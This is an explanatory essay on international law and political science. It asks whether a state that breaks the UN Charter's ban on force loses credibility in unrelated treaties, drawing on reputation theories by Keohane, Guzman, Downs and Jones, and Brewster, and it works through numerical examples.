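# Does Breaking the Rules on Force Damage a State's Credibility in Unrelated Agreements?

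## The law on force and what a reputation for keeping promises is

When a state attacks another in breach of international law, it breaks a promise it made to every other member of the United Nations. Governments that deal with it afterwards may trust its other promises less. Scholars of international law and politics disagree about whether this happens and how far any distrust extends.

Suppose a state that has not been attacked bombs a research facility in a rival country without the UN Security Council's approval. Two years later, the same government proposes a treaty on fishing quotas to the rival and to a dozen countries that had no part in the dispute. It may have kept every fishing agreement it ever signed. Should the raid still make these countries less willing to trust it on this one? The answer matters for other agreements too. For example, a state that struck a rival's artificial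 intelligence program might later want that rival to accept limits on AI and to believe that both sides would honor them.

### The ban on force and its two exceptions

In Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the organization's 1945 founding treaty, members promise not to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has called this ban the cornerstone of the Charter. Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight*, an analysis by the think tank Security Council Report, describes it as a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside.

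The Charter leaves two exceptions. One is the right of individual or collective self-defense, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs" against a member. A state may therefore defend itself or help another that has been attacked. The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council immediately.

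The other exception is authorization by the Council. The Council first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications, or turn to military action if it considers these inadequate. Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and the agreement of its five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any one of the five can therefore block an authorization. It can also block a finding against itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement, not from those on aggression.

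These procedures partly explain why attackers so often plead self-defense, which requires only a letter, whereas authorization requires other governments' votes. In a position paper circulated at the UN, Mexico (2025) counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021. The Council never discussed ten of the self-defense reports it received in 2020, seven from 2021, one from 2022 and four from 2023. Russia cited Article 51 in its February 2022 letter on the invasion of Ukraine, attaching a speech by Vladimir Putin. When Cambodia and Thailand fought along their border in July 2025, both wrote to the Council claiming self-defense.

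The war in Iran is an example of such a dispute. The United States reported in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) that it had begun combat operations on February 28 in exercise of its right of self-defense. Finucane (2026), a former State Department attorney, replied in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the letter identifies no legal basis for the attack. Iran's foreign minister was still calling the attack a breach of the U.N. Charter in a November op-ed, as Hindustan Times reported in *Iran's foreign minister Abbas Araghchi accuses US and Israel of violating international law* (2026). Ten days later, a Ukrainian spokesman cited the Charter to defend a strike on a Russian corvette off Libya as lawful self-defense and denied that Kyiv was spreading the war, according to Meduza's *Ukraine invokes U.N. Charter in defense of its strike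 on Russian warship* (2026).

States disagree about the rule on force as well as the facts of each case. Many hold that an armed attack must actually occur before anyone may respond with force, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of some 120 countries, reaffirmed that position in January 2024. A smaller group, largely the United States and its allies, accepts force against an imminent attack. Several of the same governments also claim a right to strike armed groups inside another country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. A raid on a facility that might one day produce a weapon is illegal under the stricter test, while under the looser one its legality depends on how near the danger was, which outsiders can seldom check.

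So whether a use of force broke the law is often contested, and this affects the attacker's reputation. Only governments that reject its plea of self-defense see a broken promise and have reason to trust it less. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, notes that uncertainty about what a rule means weakens any damage to reputation, because observers cannot tell what the conduct reveals. An attacker thus has reason to argue its case even when few believe it. Staying silent can also count against it, since the International Court of Justice, in its judgment on US operations against Nicaragua, treated a missing report as possible evidence that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defense.

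### Compliance reputation, resolve and popularity

A state's compliance reputation is what others believe, from its past conduct, about how reliably it keeps its legal commitments. The term comes from *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2005), which defines reputation more precisely by how much partners expect a state to give up before it breaks its word. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as it has to give up no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower amount, Y.

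Suppose, using invented numbers, that X is $10 billion, Y is $4 billion, and a treaty would cost $7 billion to honor in a bad year. Partners will expect the state with the good reputation to honor the treaty and the state with the bad one to abandon it. They will therefore offer the trustworthy state more to sign, which is why even a selfish government would look after its reputation.

Keeping a promise therefore builds no reputation if the state would have acted the same way without it. Guzman's example is a non-aggression pact between Iceland and Lesotho, which would not attack each other anyway. A breach does no harm either if everyone expected it. Other states learn little when a country in the middle of a civil war stops sending inspectors to enforce an environmental treaty. A state's reputation changes when it does something that others did not expect, given what they thought it stood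 to gain or lose. Guzman's model assumes that they know those stakes. They often have a fair idea of them in trade, but governments work hard to hide them in military matters, so inferences from a state's behavior are less reliable there.

A reputation for resolve, unlike one for keeping promises, is a belief about how willing a state is to fight or accept losses to get its way. A single raid can make a government look more dangerous to oppose but less safe to make agreements with. Thompson points out that the wish to look tough can outweigh the wish to look law-abiding, but also that a government can gain both reputations if other states accept that it is punishing a lawbreaker. Whether a bombing has this effect depends on whether other states accept the legal case for it.

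*Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review article in the journal *World Politics*, found that recent scholarship had concentrated on resolve and neglected other kinds of reputation. Much of what political scientists have established about reputation therefore concerns whether a state that backed down from a threat once will face more challenges later. Those findings do not establish whether other states will trust a state's treaty promises less after it breaks the UN Charter.

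General popularity is also distinct from a reputation for keeping promises. Thompson lists a diminished reputation and a loss of "soft power", the influence that comes from being attractive to others, as separate harms that a state may suffer for using coercion. A government can detest a neighbor and still expect it to deliver gas on the agreed dates, or like an ally whose promises it has learned to doubt. Polls that show a country's image collapsing after an invasion are therefore evidence about its popularity, and only indirect evidence about whether others trust it to keep agreements.

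### Why credibility matters when nobody enforces the agreement

The standard account of why states guard their reputation for compliance comes from Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a book about how governments might keep cooperating in the world economy once no single power dominated it. States have no government above them, so if one breaks an agreement, any penalty has to come from the other parties, which may not impose one. Even enforcing a ruling of the International Court of Justice depends on the Security Council if the losing side ignores it.

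A party to such an agreement must judge in advance whether the others will keep it. Keohane applied the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars to this problem. The seller knows whether a car is a bad one, a "lemon", but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore offer less for every car, and some good cars go unsold. In a treaty, each government knows whether it intends to comply, but the others do not. Credibility is the degree to which others believe a promise. When it is low, states pass up agreements that would benefit all of them, or demand inspections and guarantees that make the agreement more expensive.

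Keohane then asked why a selfish state would keep an agreement when it would benefit from breaking it. Suppose a government's nut-and-bolt makers want import quotas that trade rules forbid. The quotas would suit the government on that issue alone, but it also wants foreign markets to open to its semiconductors, and its partners may retaliate there. But retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates, so each partner would rather leave it to another. When Keohane wrote, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar trade treaty, had used its retaliation clause once, without effect.

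Fear of setting a bad example restrains a selfish state even less, since the harm is spread across everyone and the rule-breaker feels only a fraction of it. But the rule-breaker alone suffers from its bad reputation. Governments choose their partners, and the terms they offer, largely by whom they expect to comply, so a state that breaks its word will later find fewer partners or get worse terms. On the standard view, this prospect keeps even thoroughly selfish governments to agreements they have come to regret.

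Keohane set out three conditions for the argument. States must expect to keep dealing with one another over a series of issues, they must be able to see what the others do, and they must trust the promises of past cheaters less. His examples are tariffs, exchange rates and oil, among countries that had little use for force against one another, which he remarked helps to ensure that "sudden violent acts" do not cut their dealings short. An armed attack breaks a rule, but it also puts in doubt the future dealings that make a reputation valuable.

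It remains unclear how strongly concern for reputation restrains states. Guzman described reputation as "a thumb on the scale" and conceded that other interests overwhelm the law more often in national security than in trade. His concession is about whether fear for its reputation will stop a government from attacking, not whether others will trust that government less afterwards. A state may attack knowing that later negotiators will be warier of it, because it judges the target to be more important.

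### What makes a later agreement unrelated

An agreement can be unrelated to an attack because it deals with a different subject. Scholars use the term "issue area" for a group of agreements that governments treat as one subject. Under Keohane's test, issues belong together if governments handle them in the same negotiations and through the same, or closely coordinated, bureaucracies. These groupings change over time. In the 1930s there was no "oceans" issue area, because governments dealt separately with the questions they later grouped under that name. In the 1960s trade in cotton textiles had its own international agreement, separate from trade in synthetic fibers. A fishing treaty clearly deals with a different subject from a bombing raid, but an agreement to inspect laboratories like the one the attacker bombed is harder to classify. The answer may depend on which ministry sends the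 negotiators.

An agreement can also be unrelated because it involves a different partner. In the opening case, a fishing treaty with the state that suffered the raid has the same partner but a different subject. A non-aggression pact with a third state, one that was neither attacker nor target, still concerns force but has a different partner. A fishing treaty with a third state differs in both respects. It is the clearest test of whether distrust spreads, because the third state suffered no deaths or damage in the raid. Even this treaty is not wholly unrelated to the attack. The attacker made its Charter promise to every member, so the third state is also a party to the treaty that the attacker broke. Thompson also observes that coercion tends to make countries beyond the target feel threatened.

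Keohane described reputation as a single asset, though he added that international rules help governments judge one another on specific issues. In 2002, George Downs and Michael Jones opened the question of how reputations divide by arguing that a state has several. Guzman later left it to further research whether they divide by issue area, by government or by pair of countries.

If third states do turn down the fishing treaty, lost trust is only one possible reason. They may have concluded that a government which broke the Charter will break this agreement too. They may expect it to comply but refuse in order to punish it for the raid, which political scientists call linkage when one subject is used as leverage over another. Relations may be so bad, with ambassadors withdrawn and voters angry, that nobody can hold the talks. Or they may fear the attacker more than before and avoid any commitment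 that would expose or weaken them if they were attacked next. Only the first reason involves compliance reputation, and counting signed and unsigned treaties does not show which reason applied.

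## Whether a state has one reputation or several

A third state that refuses a fishing treaty with the attacker out of distrust is using an act of war to predict whether the attacker would keep a promise about fishing. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much one broken promise reveals about a state's other promises. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, found that the dominant view among scholars was that a breach reveals a great deal. The economist Scott Barrett, for example, had warned that even a single breach could start a general decline in respect for law. Downs and Jones thought that most breaches reveal much less.

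### The case for a single reputation

Downs and Jones complained that nobody had explained in detail why a state should have only one reputation, so they worked out two possible explanations themselves.

One possible basis for a single reputation is national character. A state may have a lasting trait, such as its leaders' ideology or its geopolitical position, that makes it more or less inclined to keep promises of every kind. Any breach is then evidence about that trait, and so about whether the state will keep its other promises. On this view, a government that violates the UN Charter's ban on force shows how it regards rules in general, and its partners in a fishing agreement should trust it less.

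Downs and Jones objected that an honest person is honest in all dealings, so a state with a fixed character should keep all its treaties about equally well. In practice, states comply with some treaties much more than others, even on the same subject. Guzman's answer to other critics of reputation weakens this objection, because it points out that compliance rates will differ anyway when the stakes differ. A state with one fixed limit on what it will give up to keep its word will honor treaties that demand little and break some that demand a lot. An uneven record is therefore consistent with a state having either one reputation or several. The two views differ on whether other governments, after allowing for the stakes, still learn something about one treaty from a breach of another.

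The other explanation is that a government may decide a reputation for reliability is valuable and keep its promises everywhere to protect it. But a government that calculates in this way would also consider where reliability benefits it most, and it might then keep its trade treaties more faithfully than its environmental ones. Its partners would notice the difference and have good reason to take it into account. Downs and Jones concluded that the state then has several reputations "whether it likes it or not". Its partners have little reason to consult its average record across all its treaties.

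Downs and Jones compared the situation to hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer but cannot build a simple website. If he has just moved into the neighborhood, you may decide that he is untrustworthy and drop your plan to have him look after your house over the winter. If you have known him since childhood and he has always done his paid work well, you conclude only that he knows less about programming than he thinks, and you still let him look after the house. Downs and Jones thought that most states, except new ones and those with radically new governments, are like the teenager with a long record, so a failure in one area does not damage their reputation broadly.

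### Why states break some agreements and keep others

Most accounts of reputation tried to explain why states comply, but Downs and Jones asked why states that usually comply sometimes do not. They answered that the burden of keeping an agreement rises and falls after a government has signed it. They drew on economic models in which a player's gain from cheating changes from round to round and the other player cannot fully observe the changes. In these models, even a player who values a good reputation cheats occasionally. Similarly, in models of government borrowing, a state repays its debts in good years but may default when its income collapses.

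Abram and Antonia Chayes, who generally favored the idea of a single reputation, had traced most treaty violations to vague wording, a lack of means to comply, and unforeseen economic or political changes. Downs and Jones added that these problems do not affect all treaties equally. The convention on trade in endangered species, for instance, is far harder for the United States to enforce than for Switzerland, because the United States is much larger and has much more traffic across its borders. Many other treaties demand about the same from both countries. A mild recession might have different effects on a government's loan repayments, its human rights commitments and its compliance with a pesticide agreement. A breach caused by one of these problems is therefore weak evidence of how the state will behave under treaties that the problem does not affect.

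In theory, states could secure almost perfect compliance with a treaty by agreeing to cancel it forever after one violation, which game theorists call the "grim strategy". Governments rarely adopt it, and Downs and Jones suggested that they want to be able to commit some breaches themselves. Many members of the postwar trade treaty did not want strict enforcement because they knew that high unemployment would sometimes make them want to raise tariffs. Partners in such a treaty expect occasional lapses and do not take each one as proof of bad faith.

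The theory also depends on how much a government values an agreement. The less valuable the agreement, the less its burdens have to rise before it stops being worthwhile, so a government will abandon its less valuable agreements more often. If burdens rise enough to make it abandon a valuable agreement, it will also abandon the less valuable ones that face the same rise.

Downs and Jones concluded from these points that a breach should lower trust in another agreement only if that agreement faces the same or similar cost shocks and the violator values it no more than the broken one.

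### An example with two agreements

Suppose a government values a trade agreement at 10 a year and a fishing agreement at 4, in arbitrary units. It keeps each agreement as long as that year's burden of compliance is less than the agreement's value.

In the next case, one shock, such as a recession, sets the cost of keeping both agreements. A shock of 6 exceeds the value of the fishing agreement but not that of the trade agreement, so the government breaks only the fishing agreement. A shock of 11 exceeds the value of both, so the government breaks both. No common shock can make the government break the trade agreement and keep the fishing one.

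An outsider who learns that the government has broken the trade agreement can therefore be sure that the fishing agreement has failed too, whereas a breach of the fishing agreement shows only that the shock was greater than 4. Under condition (2), breaking a highly valued commitment is more damaging than breaking a minor one because it shows that the shock was large enough to defeat every less valuable agreement exposed to it.

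Suppose instead that the two costs are independent. The cost of the trade agreement depends on whether there is a recession, and the cost of the fishing agreement depends on the size of the fish stock. If the government breaches one agreement, other states then learn nothing about whether it will keep the other, however much it valued the one it broke.

To see how much an outsider should revise its expectations, suppose the cost is 2 in seven years out of ten, 6 in two years and 11 in one. The chances of a breach in a given year are then as follows.

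| What the outsider knows | Chance that the trade agreement fails | Chance that the fishing agreement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this year | 10% | 30% |
| Trade agreement broken, common shock | (already broken) | 100% |
| Fishing agreement broken, common shock | 33% | (already broken) |
| Trade agreement broken, independent shocks | (already broken) | 30% |
| Fishing agreement broken, independent shocks | 10% | (already broken) |

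The third row shows a small gap in condition (2). After a breach of the fishing agreement, the outsider should worry somewhat more about the trade agreement, because a third of the shocks that would lead the government to break the first would also lead it to break the second. The condition holds fully only if the outsider can also see that the government kept the trade agreement that year, since the shock must then have been smaller than 10.

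The table also covers only one year. A breach matters in later years only if partners learn from it that such shocks are more common than they thought, or that the government values its agreements less than they thought.

### How the two conditions apply to an armed attack

To apply condition (1), a government has to ask what made it hard for the attacker to keep its Charter promise. The attacker may have feared a rival's growing strength, faced public anger after an attack on its own people, or seen a chance to win quickly. Similar pressures could lead it to abandon an arms control treaty or refuse inspectors, but they have little to do with how hard it is to respect a cod quota. After a brief raid, the third state in the opening case would therefore have no reason to doubt that the attacker will keep the fishing treaty. But in a long war, the attacker might close fishing grounds to foreign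 boats or need its patrol ships elsewhere. The same shock would then affect its compliance with both the fishing treaty and the ban on force.

Downs and Jones did not think the theory shelters an attacker from most of the consequences for its reputation. They admitted that little was known about which shocks affect which treaties, but they gave security agreements "a claim to centrality" because a major security shock is likely to affect trade and human rights agreements as well. They said the same of trade agreements, since recessions affect compliance in many fields. Violations of environmental and human rights treaties seemed to them to have narrower implications, so they expected reputation to improve compliance most in trade and security. By their account, an unlawful attack is among the violations from which distrust should spread furthest.

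Even so, this spread differs from what a single reputation would produce. Partners who reason as Downs and Jones describe conclude that the attacker may face another security crisis, not that it is dishonest, and they ask which promises it would keep in such a crisis. They should become more cautious about a treaty on the export of sensitive technology, which a government might suspend in a security crisis, but hardly more cautious about one on postal rates.

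Later writers have given a different reason for the ranking of subjects. According to *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation*, a book chapter by Judith Kelley, some scholars hold that reputation matters most in trade and security because important allies and trade partners would rather tolerate abuses on "soft" issues such as human rights than disrupt higher priorities. That argument is about what partners are willing to do about a violation, while Downs and Jones's is about what the violation gives them reason to believe.

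Condition (2) is harder to apply, because it is unclear what the attacker should be said to value. One candidate is the ban on force as a whole. A small country with a weak army depends on the ban for its safety. If it breaks the ban, the pressure must have been extreme, and under similar pressure others could not rely on it to keep any commitment it values less. A great power that relies on its own forces may value the ban much less, so when it attacks, others learn little about whether it will keep the treaties it values more. The state most able to attack others may therefore lose the least trust by doing so.

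The other candidate is the attacker's relationship with the state it attacked. Governments can respect the ban toward their friends while breaking it toward a rival, much as they can honor one alliance and neglect another. Downs and Jones discussed such a case in Haiti. After a small number of Haitian security forces turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, a US policymaker reportedly lamented the damage to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubted that anyone then rushed to call Germany to confirm that the United States would still defend it, because it would never have occurred to the Germans that Washington valued the two commitments equally.

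By the same reasoning, a close ally of the attacker has little to fear when the attacker bombs a state it never valued. Small states that the attacker values as little as the target can learn much more from the bombing. The dozen countries in the opening case might therefore draw different conclusions from the same raid. Downs and Jones called it disconcerting that reputation most protects the states that need protection least.

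Their theory does not determine which of these two interpretations is right, and the answer affects how far distrust should spread. Distrust should remain narrow if the attacker has broken only a low-value relationship with a rival. If it has broken an agreement with all UN members that it was supposed to value highly, distrust should extend to many other agreements that a security crisis could affect. A government that already expects little from the attacker loses little by choosing the more pessimistic interpretation.

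Two further features of the ban on force make an attack more damaging than the theory's usual examples. First, trade partners tolerate an occasional tariff, but similar tolerance is less plausible here because the Charter's self-defense clause already makes an exception for emergencies. An attacker whose plea of self-defense fails cannot easily claim that the other members meant to allow for its case. Second, governments have few occasions to show whether they will keep a promise about war. Downs and Jones noted that a new government soon builds separate records on different trade agreements, but that this takes longer in security, where alliances are seldom tested. If a government attacks soon after taking power, others may therefore have little else by which to judge it.

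### Bananas, UN dues and what they establish

Downs and Jones supported their theory with examples rather than a systematic test. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the United States and its European allies were in a trade dispute over bananas. Americans accused the European Union of protectionism and of a weak commitment to multilateralism, yet the allies kept fighting Yugoslavia together. The pressures on the banana trade had little to do with those on the alliance, and no government concluded that a partner's conduct in the trade dispute would make it unreliable in war.

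This is good evidence against the strongest version of a single reputation, in which any breach damages trust everywhere. It is much weaker evidence about unlawful attacks, because it concerns whether distrust from a trade dispute spread to a military alliance. Condition (2) predicts the least effect in that direction, since the allies presumably valued their alliance far more than the rules on bananas. Evidence on whether distrust spreads from unlawful force to trade would be more informative. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster 2009) notes that an independent commission described NATO's bombing as illegal but legitimate. The same war therefore offered a chance to study whether governments that considered the bombing unlawful came to trust NATO members less on trade, but Downs and Jones did not pursue that question.

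In Downs and Jones's example of American debts, the United States had fallen behind on its dues to the UN but had paid its bills to NATO. They wrote that officials in the UN Secretary-General's office and European officials dealing with NATO knew about both records, but that each group based its policies on the record with its own organization. If this is right, a state can have different reputations even on a single subject, depending on the partner and the value of the relationship. But Downs and Jones offered no interviews or documents to show what the officials believed.

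They also observed that the literature contained almost no examples of a breach in one field, such as the environment, endangering a state's reputation in every other field. This would be strong evidence against a single reputation if scholars had looked for such cases and failed to find them, but it is weaker if lost trust leaves few traces. A government that doubts a partner may ask for an extra inspection or decide not to propose a treaty, and a historian would have trouble connecting either decision to a bombing several years earlier.

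Downs and Jones also conceded that governments may not be able to make the fine distinctions their theory requires. A government would have to track each partner's record on every kind of agreement, judge how much the partner values each one, and estimate which shocks would affect several at once. A small foreign ministry with a few dozen diplomats might reasonably find this too much work and fall back on a simple rule, such as being careful with any state that has recently invaded another. Under such a rule, a state would have something close to a single reputation.

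### What divided reputations mean for international law

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), a book skeptical of how much the law constrains states, the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner used Downs and Jones's argument. They accepted that states care about their reputations, and used this to help explain why pairs of countries keep treaties with each other. But they doubted that reputation could do much for treaties with many parties. One reason they gave was that a state may have a good record on trade treaties and a bad one on environmental treaties, so it makes little sense to speak of its general tendency to comply.

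Guzman replied that even if a state has separate reputations in different areas, this does not show that reputation is weak. If only a state's conduct on trade affects its reputation on trade, each decision about a trade treaty affects that reputation more than it would if many unrelated decisions counted too. Separate reputations therefore give a state a stronger reason to comply with its treaties on subjects where it expects to gain a great deal from future agreements, and a weaker reason on subjects where it wants few.

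Suppose, for example, that a state makes ten decisions about whether to comply with trade treaties and ten about environmental treaties. It hopes for future agreements worth $90 billion in trade and $10 billion on the environment, and its partners reduce what they offer in proportion to the share of promises it has broken.

If a state has a single reputation, breaching either a trade or an environmental agreement spoils a twentieth of its record and costs it a twentieth of the value of all its future agreements, or $5 billion. If it has separate reputations, a trade breach spoils a tenth of its trade record and costs $9 billion, while an environmental breach costs $1 billion. The two penalties total $10 billion in both cases, but separate reputations deter trade breaches much more than environmental ones.

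Guzman's reply is a good answer to the claim that divided reputations make reputation irrelevant, but it gives less reason to think reputation protects the ban on force. A government that wants new alliances or arms control treaties has much to lose from a bad reputation in security. One that relies on its own army and wants no such agreements could attack a neighbor and lose very little. If it had a single reputation, the attack would also put its trade deals at risk. Brewster makes the same point about human rights. A government that loses trust only on that subject will still be invited to join trade and security agreements, so the prospect of that loss will hardly deter it.

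In *The Promise of International Law*, a review of Goldsmith and Posner's book, Guzman (2006) also found a tension in their argument. Goldsmith and Posner argued that every state talks as if it respects the law because such talk is a cheap signal and silence would make the state look uncooperative. Guzman asked why a state would want to look cooperative in general if it has no general reputation to protect. He added that legal argument is often expensive, since governments pay for litigation, monitoring and long negotiations.

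The self-defense claims that attackers submit do not show whether a state has a general reputation, because an attacker that cared only about future security agreements would have the same reason to submit one.

In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (2021), Goldsmith and Posner acknowledged that critics had accused them of using an impoverished idea of reputation, and replied that their models were deliberately simple. They also argued that events had supported their skepticism. Among other examples, they said that the United States had expanded the exception for self-defense so far that nothing is left of the ban on force. If other governments agree, Downs and Jones's theory has the awkward implication that as powerful states come to value the ban less, each new breach by one of them reveals less about whether it will keep its other agreements.

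### Later versions of the theory

Guzman's 2008 book *How International Law Works* took a position between the two extremes. According to Brewster, he compared a violation to a stone dropped in a lake, with ripples that are highest where it lands and weaken with distance. An attack would then do the most harm to trust in security agreements, less to trust in related agreements and a little to trust in a fishing treaty. Guzman expected at least some effect everywhere because a state that breaks one obligation probably gives less weight to the future. This would weaken all its promises, because the benefits of keeping them mostly come later.

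The earlier example shows how impatience can connect agreements that share no shocks. Suppose partners do not know whether a government gives future benefits full weight or only half. A patient government values the trade agreement at 10 and the fishing agreement at 4, whereas an impatient one values them at 5 and 2. A shock of 7 then affects only trade, and the government breaks the trade agreement. A patient government would have kept it, so partners who know the size of the shock can tell that this one is impatient. They should now trust the fishing agreement less, because they can expect the government to abandon it whenever the cost rises above 2, when before they thought it might keep the agreement at costs up to 4.

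This is the most persuasive argument that distrust spreads somewhat between unrelated subjects, because it does not assume that states have a mysterious national character. But it may fit armed attacks less well than unpaid debts. A government that defaults usually takes an immediate gain and leaves the consequences for later. A government that bombs a weapons program often says that it is accepting harm now to avoid a greater danger later, which is how a patient government would behave. If others believe this explanation, they may object strongly to the attack without seeing it as a sign of impatience.

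Brewster argued that a breach in one field need not lower trust in others. A government may break a treaty because it dislikes the policy the treaty embodies, not because it takes legal promises lightly. If voters elect a Green party, for example, the state's treaty partners might expect the new government to keep environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor did, but to break a trade agreement that limits environmental regulation. Breaching the trade agreement would then give them no reason to doubt its promises on emissions, and might even give them a reason to trust those promises.

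The same could be true of some attacks, such as Brewster's example of using force to stop a genocide without Security Council authorization. Governments that believe that was the motive might consider the attacker unreliable on the Charter but more committed to human rights treaties. The effect depends on why other governments think the state attacked, and attackers have an incentive to claim a noble purpose.

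Brewster also asked whether a reputation belongs to a state or only to the government of the day. Her example is the detention of terrorism suspects at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged America's reputation by violating the Geneva Conventions. If other countries blamed the Bush administration's own views, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed what American voters would accept, repair would take a series of elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives the president great freedom in wartime, repair might take a constitutional change or a long record of different conduct.

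An unlawful attack can be explained in the same three ways. The third explanation is especially damaging because a later president who promises restraint cannot easily bind the next one. A state may therefore have different reputations under different governments, as well as on different subjects. A partner in a fishing agreement could distrust everything the attacking government promises but judge its successor afresh, or it could conclude that no government of that country can make a lasting promise about force.

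Such divisions also affect whether a government takes the damage into account beforehand. Brewster points out that leaders who may soon leave office have less reason to care about treaties their country might sign in ten years. *State Reputation as a Public Good* raises the further objection that a state's reputation for compliance is a public good for the diverse interests within it. People tend to contribute too little to public goods because each beneficiary would rather let others contribute. Defense officials who favor a raid, for example, may never have to negotiate a fishing treaty with the countries it alarms. Distrust could therefore spread widely across subjects and still do little to prevent attacks.

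Distrust also does not always lead to exclusion. Brewster notes that governments with the worst human rights records still regularly receive invitations to join new human rights treaties. When an agreement on, say, climate change or nuclear weapons needs as many members as possible, keeping out an unreliable state may hurt the other members more than admitting it. An attacker that continues to sign such treaties may therefore have lost the other members' trust, even though they still admit it.

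Brewster's broadest complaint is that Guzman's theory offers no way to measure the cost of a damaged reputation. A supporter can credit reputation when a state complies and say that other interests were stronger when it does not. Downs and Jones's theory has a similar problem. If a state lost trust in its trade commitments after an attack, a supporter could say that force and trade shared a source of costs, and if it kept that trust, that they did not. To test the theory, researchers would have to decide in advance which agreements face similar shocks and how much the attacker values each one. In 2021, Goldsmith and Posner observed that statistical research on international law had grown enormously but had examined particular treaties and fields, without testing general theories of how the law works.

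## What an unlawful attack tells other governments about the attacker

An unlawful attack can damage a state's credibility in an unrelated agreement, such as a fishing treaty, only if it makes other governments trust that state less, and not every attack does. In Guzman's model, a breach that everyone expected at most makes observers more certain of the opinion they already held.

### When an attack is a surprise

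Observers' expectations depend on how much the attacker would have lost by holding back. This loss from restraint might come from a rival growing stronger, for example, or from voters who wanted revenge. As in the earlier treaty example, a reliable state keeps its promise if it would lose no more than 10 by doing so, and an unreliable state only if it would lose no more than 4.

If the state would have lost 7 by holding back, only an unreliable state would have attacked, so observers learn that it is unreliable. If it would have lost 15, either kind of state would have attacked, so observers learn nothing about which kind it is. If it would have lost only 3, neither kind should have attacked, and observers must conclude that this state's limit is even lower than 4. Attacks therefore damage trust most when the state could easily have avoided them.

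Real governments know neither the limits nor the costs so precisely, so an attack shifts their beliefs without settling the matter. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows by how much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an observer sees a 0.7 chance that a state is reliable. The observer also thinks that in a crisis of this kind a reliable state would attack with probability 0.2 and an unreliable one with probability 0.6. After an attack, the chance that the state is reliable is

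(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.14 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 0.44

The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 states. Seventy are reliable, and 14 of those attack. The other 30 are unreliable, and 18 of those attack. So 14 of the 32 attackers, or about 44%, are reliable.

If the crisis were instead so severe that both kinds of state would attack with probability 0.6, 42 reliable states and 18 unreliable ones would attack. Reliable states would then make up 70% of the attackers, the same share the observer started with. An attack is evidence of unreliability only to the extent that unreliable states are more likely than reliable ones to launch it.

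Observers can also learn from restraint. With the original probabilities, 68 of the 100 states do not attack, and 56 of those are reliable. The observer's belief that a state is reliable therefore rises from 0.70 to about 0.82 when it endures a provocation without attacking. This gain in trust is smaller than the loss from attacking.

A fall from 0.70 to 0.44 in the probability that the attacker is a reliable state may matter little for a particular treaty. Suppose that a reliable state would honor a fishing treaty 95% of the time and an unreliable one 85% of the time, because the treaty demands so little. After the attack, the chance that the attacker honors it falls only from 92% to 89%. For an arms control treaty that reliable states would honor 90% of the time and unreliable ones 40%, the chance falls from 75% to 62%. Even if a state has a single reputation, then, an attack should damage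 the credibility of its promises much more on demanding subjects than on easy ones. A third state may still sign the fishing treaty after losing a good deal of trust in the attacker.

### Attacks that a government calls vital to its survival

An attacker wants other governments to believe that it would have lost 15, not 7, by holding back, so it may claim that the target threatened its survival. Governments that believe this have no reason to think the attacker less reliable than before. But any attacker can make this claim, so it is more convincing when governments with their own intelligence on the target agree, especially if they have no wish to defend the attacker.

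A plea of survival, if believed, protects the attacker's credibility on unrelated subjects but weakens it on the subject of the attack. Other governments predict its behavior from both its reliability and the loss it would suffer by holding back. Suppose it convinces everyone that leaving a rival's weapons program alone would have meant a loss of 15, which is more than even a reliable state would accept. Others may still trust its promises about fishing, but they should not believe a promise to leave the program alone if the rival restarts it.

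The attacker's promise may still be credible if something other than reputation supports it. Guzman gives the example of an agreed border that states respect because crossing it would probably mean war. A target that can retaliate forcefully may therefore believe the attacker's promise of restraint even if it considers the attacker's word worthless, while targets without that ability have to rely more on the attacker's reputation.

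The plea that survival was at stake also becomes less convincing with repetition. If a government makes it every few years, others will suspect either that the government exaggerates or that it often faces pressures strong enough to make it break its promises. Either suspicion gives them reason to ask for guarantees.

How much a breach harms a state's reputation depends on more than what the state would have lost by complying. According to *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (Blandford 2011), an earlier article by Guzman listed the severity of the violation, the reasons for it, how far other states know of it, and how clear the commitment and the violation were. An air raid or an invasion is severe and usually public, so most of the argument afterwards is about the attacker's reasons and whether it broke a clear rule.

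### Whether observers blame the state or its leader

When the government that ordered an attack loses an election, the damage to the state's credibility may or may not carry over to its successor, as in the Guantanamo example. Brewster points out that foreign governments can easily observe elections, so they may give less weight to what the old government did.

Blandford doubts that other governments will discount the attack so readily. Foreigners find another country's politics hard to understand, and they rarely reconsider their view of the country after a change of government unless they see strong new evidence that it is keeping its commitments. When he wrote, essentially the same people had also long been making the decisions in the states that Western governments considered most threatening, such as China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

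Two experiments measured how much of a state's reputation survives a change of leader, although they tested reputations for resolve, not for keeping promises. The first, reported in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018), used 1,804 Americans recruited online in August 2014. Participants read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B and estimated how likely A was to back down. The experiment randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether the same leader had been in charge then, whether the leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy, and which country was stronger.

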